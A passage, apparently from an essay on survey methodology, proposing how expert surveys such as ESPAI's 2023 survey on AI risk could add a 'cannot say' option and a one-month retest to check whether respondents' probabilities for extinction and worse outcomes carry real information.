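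The questions also need a "cannot say" option. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. That high rate limits bias from missing answers, but it doesn't show which respondents had an opinion and which just filled in the box. A random half of each group could be offered the option "I have no basis for a number" before entering any figures. If 40 percent choose it and answers of 5 percent are much rarer than in the other half, many people who answered 5 percent without that option probably didn't know. The survey should report the share who chose the option and never count them as zeros.

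Finally, some respondents should answer again a month later in a different format, to test whether the separate question is worth asking. Researchers would check whether each person's original combined figure for "extinction or worse" predicts their later answer about the worse outcome just as well alone as it does together with their original figure for the worse outcome. If it does, the separate question has added nothing. That would happen if everyone assigned the same fraction of the total to the worse outcome, or if they made up a new fraction each time.

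If nearly everyone answered 0 both times, and the "1 in X" groups also gave very small probabilities, that would instead suggest that researchers consider these futures negligible.
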